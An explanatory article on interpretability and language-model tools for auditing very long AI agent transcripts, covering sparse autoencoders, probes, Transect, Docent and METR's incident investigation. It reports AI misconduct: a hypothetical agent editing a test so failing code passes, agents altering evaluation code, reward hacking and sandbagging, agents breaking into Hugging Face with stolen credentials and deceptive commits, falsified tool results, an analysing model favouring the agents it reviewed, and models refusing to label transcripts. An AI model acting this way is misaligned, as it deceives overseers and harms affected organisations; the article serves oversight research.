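# Multiscale interpretability for auditing very long AI agent transcripts

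## What an auditor asks of a long agent run, and why existing tools struggle

Interpretability is the study of how a neural network arrives at its outputs, through the numbers it computes along the way. Multiscale interpretability does this at several levels of detail, from a single word to a whole working session. The demand for it comes from AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop, use tools such as a code editor or a web browser, and choose their next step on their own. An auditor who has to vouch for an agent's work starts from the transcript, which is the record of that work.

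*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a run of about 13 million tokens in which an agent had to answer a machine-learning research question and write the paper. (A token is the unit of text a model processes, usually a word or part of a word.) The lead agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents. The run went through compaction eight times, with a summary replacing earlier parts of the agent's context each time so that the run could continue. Most tools for looking inside a model were developed on far shorter texts. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that analysing a prompt of only tens of words takes a few hours of human effort. The agent run is about five orders of magnitude longer than such a prompt.

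### What a transcript contains

A run begins with the task, the list of tools, and any standing instructions from the developer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that follows. The model writes a completion, which often includes reasoning and usually calls a tool. The tool's result or error message goes back into the model's context, and the model writes again. This repeats until the model submits an answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or cost. The transcript records the run as a series of turns, each of which is one uninterrupted message or action by one party.

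Even getting a complete transcript takes some care. Kirgis and colleagues note that the benchmark, the software around the model and the model's provider may each add instructions, so it can be difficult to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Tool results matter as well as the model's own words. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) recall that error messages in AgentHarm, an agent benchmark, exposed a file path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was being evaluated, and researchers discovered this only later.

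Suppose a coding agent is asked to make a failing test suite pass in a company's billing software. It works for 600 turns and leaves a transcript of 400,000 tokens in one context, without compaction. At turn 212, near token 141,000, it edits one of the tests so that rounding prices incorrectly no longer makes the test fail. The remaining 388 turns build on that edit. In its final message, the agent correctly reports that all tests pass.

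### What happens inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that process every token position in a text. Each position has a vector of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. This vector has 3,584 entries in Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer for one token. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for each possible next token.

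Attention passes information between positions. Position $i$ produces a query vector $q_i$, position $j$ produces a key vector $k_j$, and the larger the product $q_i \cdot k_j$, the more weight position $i$ gives to information from position $j$. The weights for position $i$ sum to one over all positions up to and including $i$, since no token can draw on later ones. An attention pattern is the table of these weights, with a row and a column for every token. Each layer has several attention heads, each with its own pattern.

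The single entries of an activation rarely mean anything by themselves. A model seems to represent more concepts than the vector has entries, and so it smears each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) undoes part of this mixing. It is a small network that rewrites an activation $x$ as a few active features from a large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, $d_f$ is the direction that belongs to feature $f$, and the strength $z_f$ is zero for nearly every $f$. Ideally each feature stands for one concept. Researchers, or a second language model working for them, give a feature its name by looking at the texts that activate it most. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, use dictionaries of 32,768 features with a budget of 128 active ones per activation.

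A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect one chosen property, such as whether a text asks for help with a cyberattack. It scores each token, and a pooling rule, such as the mean or maximum, combines the token scores into one score for a longer span.

Neither features nor probe scores show how one thing inside the model led to another. For that, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced a method for drawing attribution graphs from features. (Theirs come from transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate the computation inside a layer.) A graph explains one output token on one prompt. Its nodes are mostly active features, and the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

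$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

the activation of the source times the strength of its linear connection to the target. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. To get this tidy sum, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed, so a graph accounts for what information moved between positions but leaves out why the model moved it. Their own example is a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph traces the answer "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally" and misses the interesting step, which is that the model looked there because the word "Aunt" came just before it.

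### Six questions

What an auditor wants to know about a run comes down to six questions, here with the billing software as the case.

1. Detection: did something happen? Did the agent tamper with a test?
2. Location: where did it happen? Which of the 600 turns holds the edit?
3. Character: what was the run like overall? Did the agent debug with care, or patch whatever complained?
4. Cause: what led to it? An ambiguous instruction, perhaps, or an error message twenty turns earlier.
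5. Hidden state: what did the model represent but not say? It may have written "updating an outdated test" while internally representing the edit as cheating.
6. Absence: can the auditor say that something did not happen, for example that the agent never copied customer data?

A final score is not enough even for detection. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent may fix a bug by understanding it or by copying a patch from the repository's history, and evaluators have caught agents modifying the evaluation code so that it reports success. Searching the transcript for telltale words is of limited help. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals in cybersecurity runs, each with a budget of up to 2.5 million tokens, by matching "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". The search caught a few cases but missed refusals that were worded differently, so they switched to a language model that grades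 whole transcripts against written categories.

The location of an error matters because failures often start early in a run. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes runs of dozens or even hundreds of steps in which a single early decision causes the failure, and calls manual tracing prohibitively expensive. In *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested automatic tracing on 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. They had computer science students mark the earliest step that introduced the decisive error. In the median run, 48 more steps followed it. A language model that read the whole log at once identified the right step in 7.6% of runs. Scanning the log in order succeeded in 5.3%, and repeatedly halving it in 3.4%. Their own method did best, at 24.1%. It retrieves candidate passages, then compares them with earlier instructions.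 On a subset of 200 runs, it reached 30% with GPT-5.6 Sol and 31.5% with Kimi K3.

People also find it hard to locate the step where a run went wrong. When two students marked the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than twenty steps apart. (Two experts then reviewed the disagreements, so the final labels are more reliable than these figures suggest.) Some of the difficulty must therefore come from the question itself, since careful readers can disagree about where an error begins. It is less clear how much comes from length. The five methods that Zhang and colleagues used for comparison scored between 30.4% and 36.4% on an older set of runs averaging 22 steps, and between 2.8% and 13.2% on the long ones, but the tasks also differ. Even the long runs average only about a quarter as many steps as the billing run has turns.

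An auditor can read every part of a run correctly and still miss its overall character. When Pilditch and colleagues divided their 13-million-token run into phases, they found mostly operational work and manuscript production, with little evidence of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses, a pattern that no single turn shows. Scores can also obscure how agents behave. In transcripts from a simulated airline help desk, Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about the same, but the simulated customers talked GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy about four times as often.

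Establishing what caused an agent's behavior takes more evidence than locating it in the transcript. Reading the text can suggest possible causes, but Kirgis and colleagues advise evaluators to avoid causal claims unless they have an experiment, or something close to one, that targets a particular intervention. For the billing run, this could mean restarting the agent from turn 211 with the suspicious error message removed. Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Anthropic's team did this with a prompt only one sentence long, which asked for the capital of the state where Dallas is located. When they swapped the model's internal representation of Texas for that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

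The same work includes two small examples of hidden state. When given a cosine too hard for it to calculate, the model sometimes wrote as if it had run a calculation, but the researchers found no evidence inside the model that it had. A different model, trained by researchers to pursue a hidden goal, was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked, even though its activations contained features related to it. Neither example comes from anything like a 600-turn run, but both show that a transcript can leave out information that an auditor could not recover by reading it more closely.

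Absence is probably the hardest of the six to establish, and in safety work it is often what people want to establish. For rare and serious events, such as a coding agent deleting a database, Kirgis and colleagues recommend keeping missed cases to a minimum, since people can check the few alarms by hand. Dubois and colleagues recommend also sampling what a scanner did *not* flag, to learn what it misses. Internal tools can miss concepts too, because an SAE or transcoder has features only for those in its dictionary. Whatever it fails to reconstruct enters an attribution graph as an "error node", which has no interpretation. On one garbled request for malware, Ameisen and colleagues found that almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that the model was not representing the concept.

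### The billing run in numbers

A single run produces little enough internal data that volume is not the obstacle to auditing it. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that one layer's activations in Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model, take up about 33 terabytes on disk for 3 billion tokens after compression, or about 11 kilobytes a token. At that rate, one layer of the billing run would fill 4.4 gigabytes and sixty layers would fill 264 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. Goodfire collected activations at 14,000 tokens a second on a machine with eight GPUs, so 400,000 tokens would take about half a minute, or rather more in practice, because attention takes more compute per token in a long context.

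Keeping every activation is harder when training a new tool on many long runs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that a training set of activations from contexts of up to a million tokens did not fit into accelerator memory, and that training probes on it cost 22 times as much as training on short texts. But an auditor who has a finished tool and only one run to examine can keep all of that run's activations.

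The trouble starts when someone has to read the data, or relate each part of it to every other part.

| Quantity in the billing run | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a turn | 400,000 ÷ 600 | about 667 tokens |
| Stored activations, one layer | 400,000 × 11 KB | 4.4 GB |
| Feature activations, one layer | 400,000 × 128 | 51.2 million |
| One attention pattern, two bytes per entry | 400,000² × 2 bytes | 320 GB |
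| Possible edges between the features of two layers | (51.2 million)² ÷ 2 | about 1.3 quadrillion |

The text alone is about 300,000 words, or roughly twenty hours of steady reading. An auditor could read one such run, but not a thousand. Inspecting the features would take far longer, since even at one second per feature activation, a single layer would take 593 days without sleep. Language models can do much of the reading, and auditors already rely on them, but Dubois and colleagues warn that these scanners often perform poorly on long inputs and advise splitting transcripts into smaller pieces. Pilditch and colleagues also worry that a model used as a judge produces more text for someone to check.

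The size of any all-pairs comparison grows with the square of the run's length, so doubling the run quadruples the space the attention pattern takes. The 320 gigabytes are for one head in one layer. Half of the pattern is empty because tokens do not attend to later ones, but that only halves the space. A model can still process such a text because the software computes the pattern piece by piece and discards it, but an auditor who wants to examine the whole pattern has to store it. The last row of the table, halved for the same reason, gives the number of edges one might have to consider when building an attribution graph between just two layers.

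Attribution graphs are already unwieldy for prompts far shorter than an agent transcript. Ameisen and colleagues report that a graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Their pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the behavior explained by a fifth, but the pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, and it explains only one output token. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) also identified which attention heads carry each edge. This took several hours per graph on ordinary GPT-2, a small model from 2019, with prompts such as "The opposite of 'large' is". Retraining the model to use far fewer attention connections cut the time to minutes, but they trained that version on sequences of 64 tokens.

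An error rate that is low enough for short texts can also be too high for long runs. A probe that fires wrongly on one token in 100,000 raises a false alarm in about one of every 500 texts of 200 tokens. On the billing run, it raises four on average. If the errors are independent, about 98% of runs of this length with no real case will contain at least one false alarm. The auditor can raise the threshold, but the probe will then miss more real cases, which weakens any claim that a run contains none.

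### Resolution and coarse-graining

Nobody can look at 51.2 million values, so an analysis has to work with fewer. Its resolution is the size of the unit it describes. The billing run can be divided into 400,000 tokens, 3,125 fixed-length blocks of 128 tokens, 600 turns, or perhaps a dozen phases, where a phase is a group of turns devoted to one piece of work. It can also be treated as a single unit. Coarse-graining means moving from a finer unit to a coarser one by replacing many values with fewer that represent them. The right resolution depends on what the auditor is looking for. For example, Dubois and colleagues note that a scanner can identify a tool timeout in an individual tool call, but needs the full context to detect inconsistency over a conversation.

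Researchers have taken four approaches to making long runs manageable. One is to summarize the text in levels, from turns to phases to the whole run, as in Transect, which links each label to the turns it describes. Der and colleagues instead average the model's activations over a turn and describe the average with a fixed number of features. Other groups keep a description at every token but separate signals that change slowly, such as the topic, from those that change with each word. The fourth approach keeps all the token-level detail and searches it for the important parts, using either probes that take little enough compute to run over every token or methods that follow only the strongest connections.

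## The case for reading the transcript at several levels of summary

Summarizing the text in levels requires only the transcript and a language model to read it, which is less than the other three approaches require. Many agents run on closed models, whose developers do not share weights or activations with outsiders, and sometimes nobody can get the activations. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns an incident in which agents running at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI systems, could not query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI's own researchers had no access to the model either, but the transcripts were still available.

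A summary is also written in words, so an auditor can use it directly. An SAE feature needs a name first, and a name that fits the texts someone checked may not fit a new one. The label "repairing the rounding tests" on turns 181 to 240 of the billing run is already readable, and an auditor who doubts it can read those sixty turns. Being able to check a summary this way is probably the best argument for coarsening the text, since anyone who can read the transcript can find the summary's errors.

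Summarizing at several levels saves reading time too. Ten words on each of the 600 turns would total 6,000 words, which takes about 25 minutes to read, compared with twenty hours for the full transcript. A sentence on each of a dozen phases fits on half a page. A hierarchy also helps the model that reads the transcript, because models read less reliably as their input grows. Each call covers only a short stretch, and a later step combines the results.

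The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built AI tools of this general kind to analyze transcripts and has used them to find and fix cheating in its own evaluations, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*. Transect is the most fully documented system for a single very long run.

### How Transect builds its timeline

Pilditch and colleagues released Transect in October 2026 as open-source software from the UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs. It takes a finished run and a configuration, called a Spec, that the analyst writes once for a family of evaluations. The Spec gives background on the task and defines a list of activity categories. If the agent delegates work, the Spec can also list possible sub-agent roles.

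Fixing the categories in advance slightly limits the analyst's choices. Someone who can still choose the judge model, rubric and unit of analysis after seeing the output can reach many different, defensible findings. Transect therefore records these choices. It also lets the analyst rename the categories without changing their definitions, to test whether the labels depend on the names. Subject experts can review the definitions before any model applies them. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 keynote abstract from ICML, describes a similar method in which experts first set the success criteria, milestones and rubrics.

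The judge settings are separate from the Spec. One model can label the run once or several times, or several models can each label it independently. When only one model labels the run, another model can review and change labels that had low confidence or disagreement, along with a random sample of the rest.

Transect then lays the run out on a timeline with one turn for each output of the lead agent. The timeline keeps the order of events but not their duration, so a turn that took three hours is as wide as one that took three seconds. Two kinds of scanner fill it in:

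- Structural scanners copy out facts that the log already contains, such as compactions, messages from a human operator and the number of tokens in each turn. They do not call a language model.
- Judged scanners ask a language model to classify what the agent was doing. One built-in scanner divides the run into phases and labels them from the Spec's vocabulary. Another assigns each sub-agent a role from the instructions it received, which may differ from what it went on to do.

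The results go into tables, and from the tables into a report that stacks all these layers on the same timeline. A reviewer can go from any label or event to the turns behind it. Transect also stores the prompt, input and model response for every label, so a second reviewer can examine the original judgments without paying for new ones. (Running the judges again may produce different labels.)

Suppose the Spec for the billing run has the categories "reproducing the failure", "fixing source code", "maintaining tests" and "writing up". The edit at turn 212 would probably be labeled "maintaining tests", which is accurate but sounds harmless. If an analyst adds a structural scanner that marks every change to a test file, the reviewer would see a test edit in the middle of the bug-fixing, follow the link and read what the agent did to the rounding check. No judge has to recognize the edit as cheating,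 but someone has to think of marking test files.

### What it found in 13 million tokens

Pilditch and colleagues' demonstration run comes from a set of "shadow evaluations", which take their research questions from finished but unpublished human papers. The question in this run was whether a detector could notice when a change in the incoming data was making a classifier for tabular data less accurate. The detector had to work without seeing the correct answers and without raising alarms over harmless changes. A human operator could help with operational problems over chat but did not direct the research.

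The judge labelled each of the lead agent's 580 outputs five times, reading up to three outputs on either side for context. It chose one main activity from a list of ten, such as "Debugging" or "Hypothesising", or answered "Other". A second set of labels described the steps specific to this project. Pilditch and colleagues kept the most common of the five answers and merged neighbouring outputs with the same label, which gave 129 phases for the second set.

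So the judge read 580 windows of at most seven outputs each, never anything close to 13 million tokens at once. The two sets of activity labels cover only the lead agent, although sub-agents generated 89% of the run's tokens. A sub-agent's work counts towards whatever the lead agent was doing when it launched that sub-agent. The timeline is therefore much more detailed about how the lead agent managed the project than about the work it delegated.

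Within those limits, the run divides into three parts. In the first, which is long, the agent sorts out permissions and resources with frequent help from the operator. In the second, it alternates between building benchmarks, evaluating models and trying to falsify results. In the last, it drafts and reviews its own work. Of the 580 outputs, 56 were labelled "Reflecting", 27 "Evidence interpretation", only two "Hypothesising" and none "Analysis design". In both "Hypothesising" outputs, the agent was giving a sub-agent the theory for a detector it had already proposed.

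Token use shows a similar pattern. Of 14.5 million "new-work" tokens (a different count from the 13 million generated), 7.8 million went to self-review, 2.9 million to writing the manuscript, and about 22,000, or 0.15%, to coming up with solutions. The original evaluators also remarked that the agents' papers offered thorough negative findings rather than new ideas.

The agent may have formed more hypotheses than the labels show. Pilditch and colleagues treat a missing label as weak evidence that the activity was missing, because a judge allowed only one label per output can miss thinking that is spread thinly over many of them. Some of the reasoning may also never have reached the transcript.

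It is harder to say how far to trust the labels that do appear. All five passes agreed on 81.7% of the outputs for the general activities and 82.1% for the project-specific ones. This measures only consistency, since a model that always mistook hypothesis-forming for reflection would produce the same wrong label every time. The paper has no human labels to compare with, so nobody knows how many of the 580 are wrong. The judge was also the same model as the agent, Claude Opus 4.7. Transect supports using several different models as judges, which would at least have exposed some disagreements, but these labels came from one.

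Some of the more solid findings did not require a judge. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the manuscript's 46 references in three bibliographic registries and found 20, plus another 8 with matching titles, while the remaining 18 had no match. In the human paper on the same question, only 4 of 69 references had no match. A missing entry does not prove that a reference is invented, but it gives a reviewer a specific reference to check.

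They also traced which agents read files that others had written. Of these 922 reads, 614 were in the folder for the paper, which is consistent with the other findings. The purpose of a read was much harder to establish, and it remained unclear for 558 of them.

Events that appear close together on a shared timeline aren't necessarily causally related. A new phase began within three steps of 18 of the operator's 57 messages, and Pilditch and colleagues warn against reading an effect into this. Their warning could be stronger, since the phase label changes every four or five outputs anyway (129 phases in 580 outputs). If the messages had fallen at random, roughly half would have had a change within three steps, but only about a third did. This is probably because many of the messages came during the long operational opening, when the agent kept doing the same kind of work.

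### Docent, an earlier and more interactive tool

In 2025, the research lab Transluce released Docent, a tool for transcripts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Users explore the transcripts with the help of a language model, without defining categories beforehand. Some of the behavior Docent uncovered was odd, such as GPT-4o writing nonsense about "chestnut facts" after failing repeatedly at a task.

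The more useful example comes from InterCode, a benchmark often used to assess AI hacking ability. Docent showed that agents were trying to use software packages missing from their test environment. Adding the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%. This is stronger evidence than anything in the Transect demonstration, because someone acted on the finding and the success rate rose.

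Pilditch and colleagues contrast Transect with Docent, which by October 2026 had become one of the field's established tools. They describe Docent as a way to look for patterns interactively across many transcripts. Transect applies the same Spec to each run, which makes the results easier to compare but gives the analyst less freedom to investigate something unexpected.

### Summaries and SAE features on the same games

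*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied both hierarchical summaries and SAEs to the same records, which makes it possible to compare what each method finds. The records came from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven powers negotiate, form alliances and break them. A language model, Qwen3-235B, learned to play by reinforcement learning, and the study examined how its behavior changed over 25 training steps. Most of the analysis used 900 game records of about 50,000 tokens each, an eighth as long as the billing run.

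Gemini 2.5 Flash first summarized each game in about 10,000 tokens, then condensed the 36 game summaries from each training batch into one 10,000-token summary. These steps shortened each batch's 1.8 million tokens of play by a factor of 180. Claude Opus 4.5 read the batch summaries and proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

Yan and colleagues used an SAE from Gemma, an open model separate from the agent, which read the game records in overlapping stretches of 1,024 tokens. SAEs can therefore help with closed models too, as long as the aim is to describe the text and not the agent's internal state. For each feature, the team reduced its activations on the agent's own words to one value per game, such as the mean or maximum, and checked whether this value rose or fell during training. Single features were often uninteresting even when correctly explained, so the team had a language model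 group similar ones into "meta-features".

The summaries showed developments over whole games, such as coordinated alliances against Germany and fewer mistakes with tools. The features picked up habits of speech that the summaries had mostly lost: posing as Napoleon with royal titles, issuing ultimatums, and self-correcting mid-thought.

During training, the agent received a small reward for each message it sent in certain phases, and one feature showed it sending duplicates. While looking into this, the researchers noticed that it had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. A keyword search confirmed both behaviors.

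Yan and colleagues then tested the hypotheses in two ways. Three experts judged how helpful each one was and how easily they could apply it to new examples. Language models also guessed which of two 250-token excerpts came from early in training and which came from late, with and without the hypothesis. The last column gives the number of hypotheses that significantly improved the guesses.

| Source of hypotheses | Helpful (experts) | Easy to apply (experts) | Improved the models' guesses |
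|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical summaries | 0.90 | 0.86 | 3 of 14 |
| Single SAE features | 0.63 | 0.72 | 9 of 20 |
| Grouped SAE features | 0.85 | 0.83 | 26 of 29 |

The experts liked the summaries best, but the summaries did worst in the guessing test. Part of this is a serious problem for summaries, since a plausible sentence about a whole run may not help anyone recognize the behavior in the text. But the test also suits the kind of pattern that SAE features pick up, because each excerpt is only 250 tokens, or half a percent of a game. An excerpt that short can easily show a royal title, but it may not show a growing hostility to Germany, even if the hostility is real.

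People had mixed results on the same task. Thirty-two volunteers gave 277 responses on 18 hypotheses, or about 15 for each, so the individual figures are rough. The hypothesis that the agent had learned to divide the map into "your area" and "my area" raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points. A hypothesis about switching into foreign languages lowered it by 28 points, partly because several of the pairs contained no foreign language. The only hypothesis from the summaries that helped was the one about Germany, which raised accuracy by 41 points.

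The last test was to put the findings to use. An untrained Qwen3 model played France in ten games with its usual instructions and in ten more with a list of ten behaviors drawn from the grouped features. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, a gain of 14.2%. Yan and colleagues report this as clearly significant, with $t = 2.91$ and $p = 0.006$. The figures do not quite fit together. If the reported spreads of 2.24 and 8.06 are standard deviations, ten games on each side give

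$$t = \frac{43.65 - 38.20}{\sqrt{(8.06^2 + 2.24^2)/10}} \approx 2.06,$$

which is borderline. The published value would fit twenty games on each side. And since all ten behaviors came from SAE features, the experiment does not show whether advice from the summaries would have worked as well.

### The automated reader makes mistakes

The main objection to this method is that a language model reads the transcript. If it misinterprets a turn, the mistake carries into the phase label and then into the account of the whole run. A reader can catch the mistake by following the link back to the source, but nobody can follow every link. METR's investigation is an example of this with real material and a deadline.

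The OpenAI agents had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible. About 1,200 agents found an unintended way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had six days on OpenAI's premises to work out what had happened. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and a dump of 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They spent roughly $400,000 on model use, or about $300 per transcript, ignoring the message board.

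The investigators also used a hierarchy. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every context window in the transcripts looking for a given behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. It listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other instances of the model, which METR calls analysis agents, read the top-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, then wrote reports. The investigators read reports and selected passages. They ran twelve of these sweeps over the full set of transcripts, and the analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages.

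METR describes several errors in the analysis. One analysis agent left out a large amount of data when drawing a figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. An open-ended search for interesting events returned many claims that did not hold up. A search for falsified tool results found 96 affected transcripts but missed several cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board.

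A subtler problem was that GPT-5.6 Sol's analyses tended to favor the agent under review. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The analysis agent's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the case, it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. GPT-5.6 Sol also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied in its analysis, but is not confident that investigators would have noticed if it had.

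To find out whether they had all the relevant transcripts, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for where each was written. The agent found the exact action for 93 and the likely author for another six. The same check on an earlier, smaller set of about 285 transcripts had revealed that most of the activity was missing. It also showed that a search can miss messages, since the agent traced only three of fifteen messages about the attack, while OpenAI traced six of the same fifteen with a more detailed search.

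The investigators also tested their reconstructed timestamps. The transcripts recorded no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw a clock. To test the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

Questions about who wrote a message and when have definite answers. METR most wanted to know whether agents were being deceptive and how well groups of agents cooperated, which are much harder to check. It had to rely on spot checks for this, and these were slow because a single passage made little sense without a lot of context. METR didn't even have time to take in much of the analysis from three of the twelve sweeps. It believes that a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. It also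 says that the investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI, and both claims seem plausible.

*How good are slop-vestigators?* (2026) tests models on this kind of work by having them investigate a message board used by agents and write a report. Most of the score depends on how many of the known findings the report includes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average score, 51.5%, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 48.6%. The newer GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.4%, partly because it was worse at choosing which findings to report. That is a weakness in summarizing as much as in reading, and a fixed set of categories would partly avoid it.

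Models do better when they only have to decide whether a particular kind of misconduct took place. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested this on METR's collection of human-labelled agent transcripts. They used five models, from the small GPT-5 nano to GPT-6 Astra, and kept METR's original instructions as far as possible. With the threshold set to flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking (cheating to get a better score) and about 80% of the sandbagging (an agent hiding what it can do). Most of the sandbagging cases are artificial, though. Someone told a model to do badly and then removed the instruction from the record of its reasoning.

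Some of the strongest models refused to take part. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 would not label the transcripts, and Fable 5.1 refused every request in the message board benchmark. OpenAI's cybersecurity filters interfered with METR's investigation until the company switched them off for it. An outside auditor may not get such an exemption, so even an audit done without help from the closed model's developer can depend on the developer of the model that reads the transcripts.

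When misconduct is rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain reward hacking and the auditor catches 98 of them. It will also flag 495 of the 9,900 transcripts without reward hacking, so only about one alarm in six is real. At ten minutes each, the false alarms would take a person more than 80 hours to review. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms*, a news report on the study, gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches.

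Hall and Thompson conclude that today's AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common a type of misconduct is, but that the models they tested are not a feasible way to catch nearly every case. Kirgis and colleagues advise having people check rare and serious events by hand. Given these numbers, there may be too many alarms for that, unless each one comes with a few turns that show whether it is correct.

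## The case for averaging activations over a turn

Averaging over turns starts from the model's activations instead of the text of the transcript. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of research notes from Anthropic, write that token-level SAEs produce too many feature activations to go through, and that many of the features are "boring" because they track syntax or particular words. They therefore average the residual stream over all the tokens in a turn and train an SAE on the averages. Each turn then gets one short list of features, regardless of its length.

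For the billing run, 128 active features on each of 600 turns make 76,800 feature activations per layer, instead of 51.2 million. At one second each, an auditor would need about 21 hours to go through them, still about as long as reading the transcript. If each feature's name is seven words long, the full list is about 540,000 words, which is longer than the transcript. The list is useful because an auditor can sort and search it rather than read it all, for example by looking at the five strongest features of each turn or finding the turns where one feature is unusually strong.

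### What the average keeps

Suppose a turn has $T$ tokens, with activations $x_1, \dots, x_T$ at some layer. A turn-averaged SAE takes their mean as its input and learns to reconstruct it:

$$\bar{x} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t, \qquad L = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{x}(\bar{x}) \rVert^2 .$$

Here $\hat{x}(\bar{x})$ is the usual sum of a few dictionary directions. The dictionary has the same size and budget as the per-token SAE that Der and colleagues trained for comparison.

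An ordinary SAE can also produce a list of features for a turn, by encoding each token separately and combining the results with a pooling rule. But it learned its dictionary by reconstructing single tokens, so many of its features stand for single words. A turn-averaged SAE only has to represent what is left after averaging.

To see what that is, split each activation into the mean of its turn and a remainder:

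$$x_t = \bar{x} + r_t, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = 0 .$$

The remainder $r_t$ is the difference between a token's activation and the turn's average, $\bar{x}$. The remainders sum to zero, so they vanish from the average. If a turn is about tax law, or the agent flatters the user throughout it, most of the token activations probably reflect this, and so does $\bar{x}$. Information specific to one token, such as its being a comma, mostly ends up in $r_t$. Averaging should therefore preserve topic, style and conduct better than exact wording.

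In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that averaged activations contain information about how a model behaves. They had three open models (27 to 70 billion parameters) play 275 roles, and averaged the activations over all response tokens to get a vector for each role. The main direction of variation ran from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to roles close to the default assistant, such as consultants and reviewers. When they pushed activations towards the assistant end, the models gave significantly fewer harmful answers to prompts that used role-play to get around their safety training, so the direction influences behavior and does not just correlate with it.

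Lu and colleagues also tracked the averages through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the default in coding and writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. In ordinary chat responses, the role directions explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variation in activations, and the rest probably reflects content and syntax. An SAE trained on averages should therefore use more of its dictionary to represent what a turn is about than how the model is behaving.

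### Keeping the remainder as well

Two other designs keep the token detail. A decoupled SAE has separate features for the two parts of each activation:

$$L_{\text{decoupled}} = \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}} \rVert^2 + \lVert r_t - \hat{r}_t \rVert^2 .$$

Adding the two reconstructions gives back the token's activation. A nested SAE uses one dictionary for both jobs:

$$L_{\text{nested}} = \lVert x_t - \hat{x}_t^{\,\text{all}} \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \lVert \bar{x} - \hat{\bar{x}}^{\,\text{inner}} \rVert^2 .$$

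All 32,768 features together reconstruct each token, but the first half, the inner features, must also reconstruct the turn's mean by themselves. The weight $\alpha$ is 1, so both reconstructions count equally. Reconstructing the mean encourages the inner features to represent what the tokens of a turn have in common, and leaves more of the detail to the outer features.

The table gives reconstruction errors on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is what a fixed guess would score.

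| SAE | What it reconstructs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-averaged | Turn means | 0.097 |
| Turn-averaged | Single tokens | 1.799 |
| Per-token | Single tokens | 0.162 |
| Nested | Single tokens | 0.167 |

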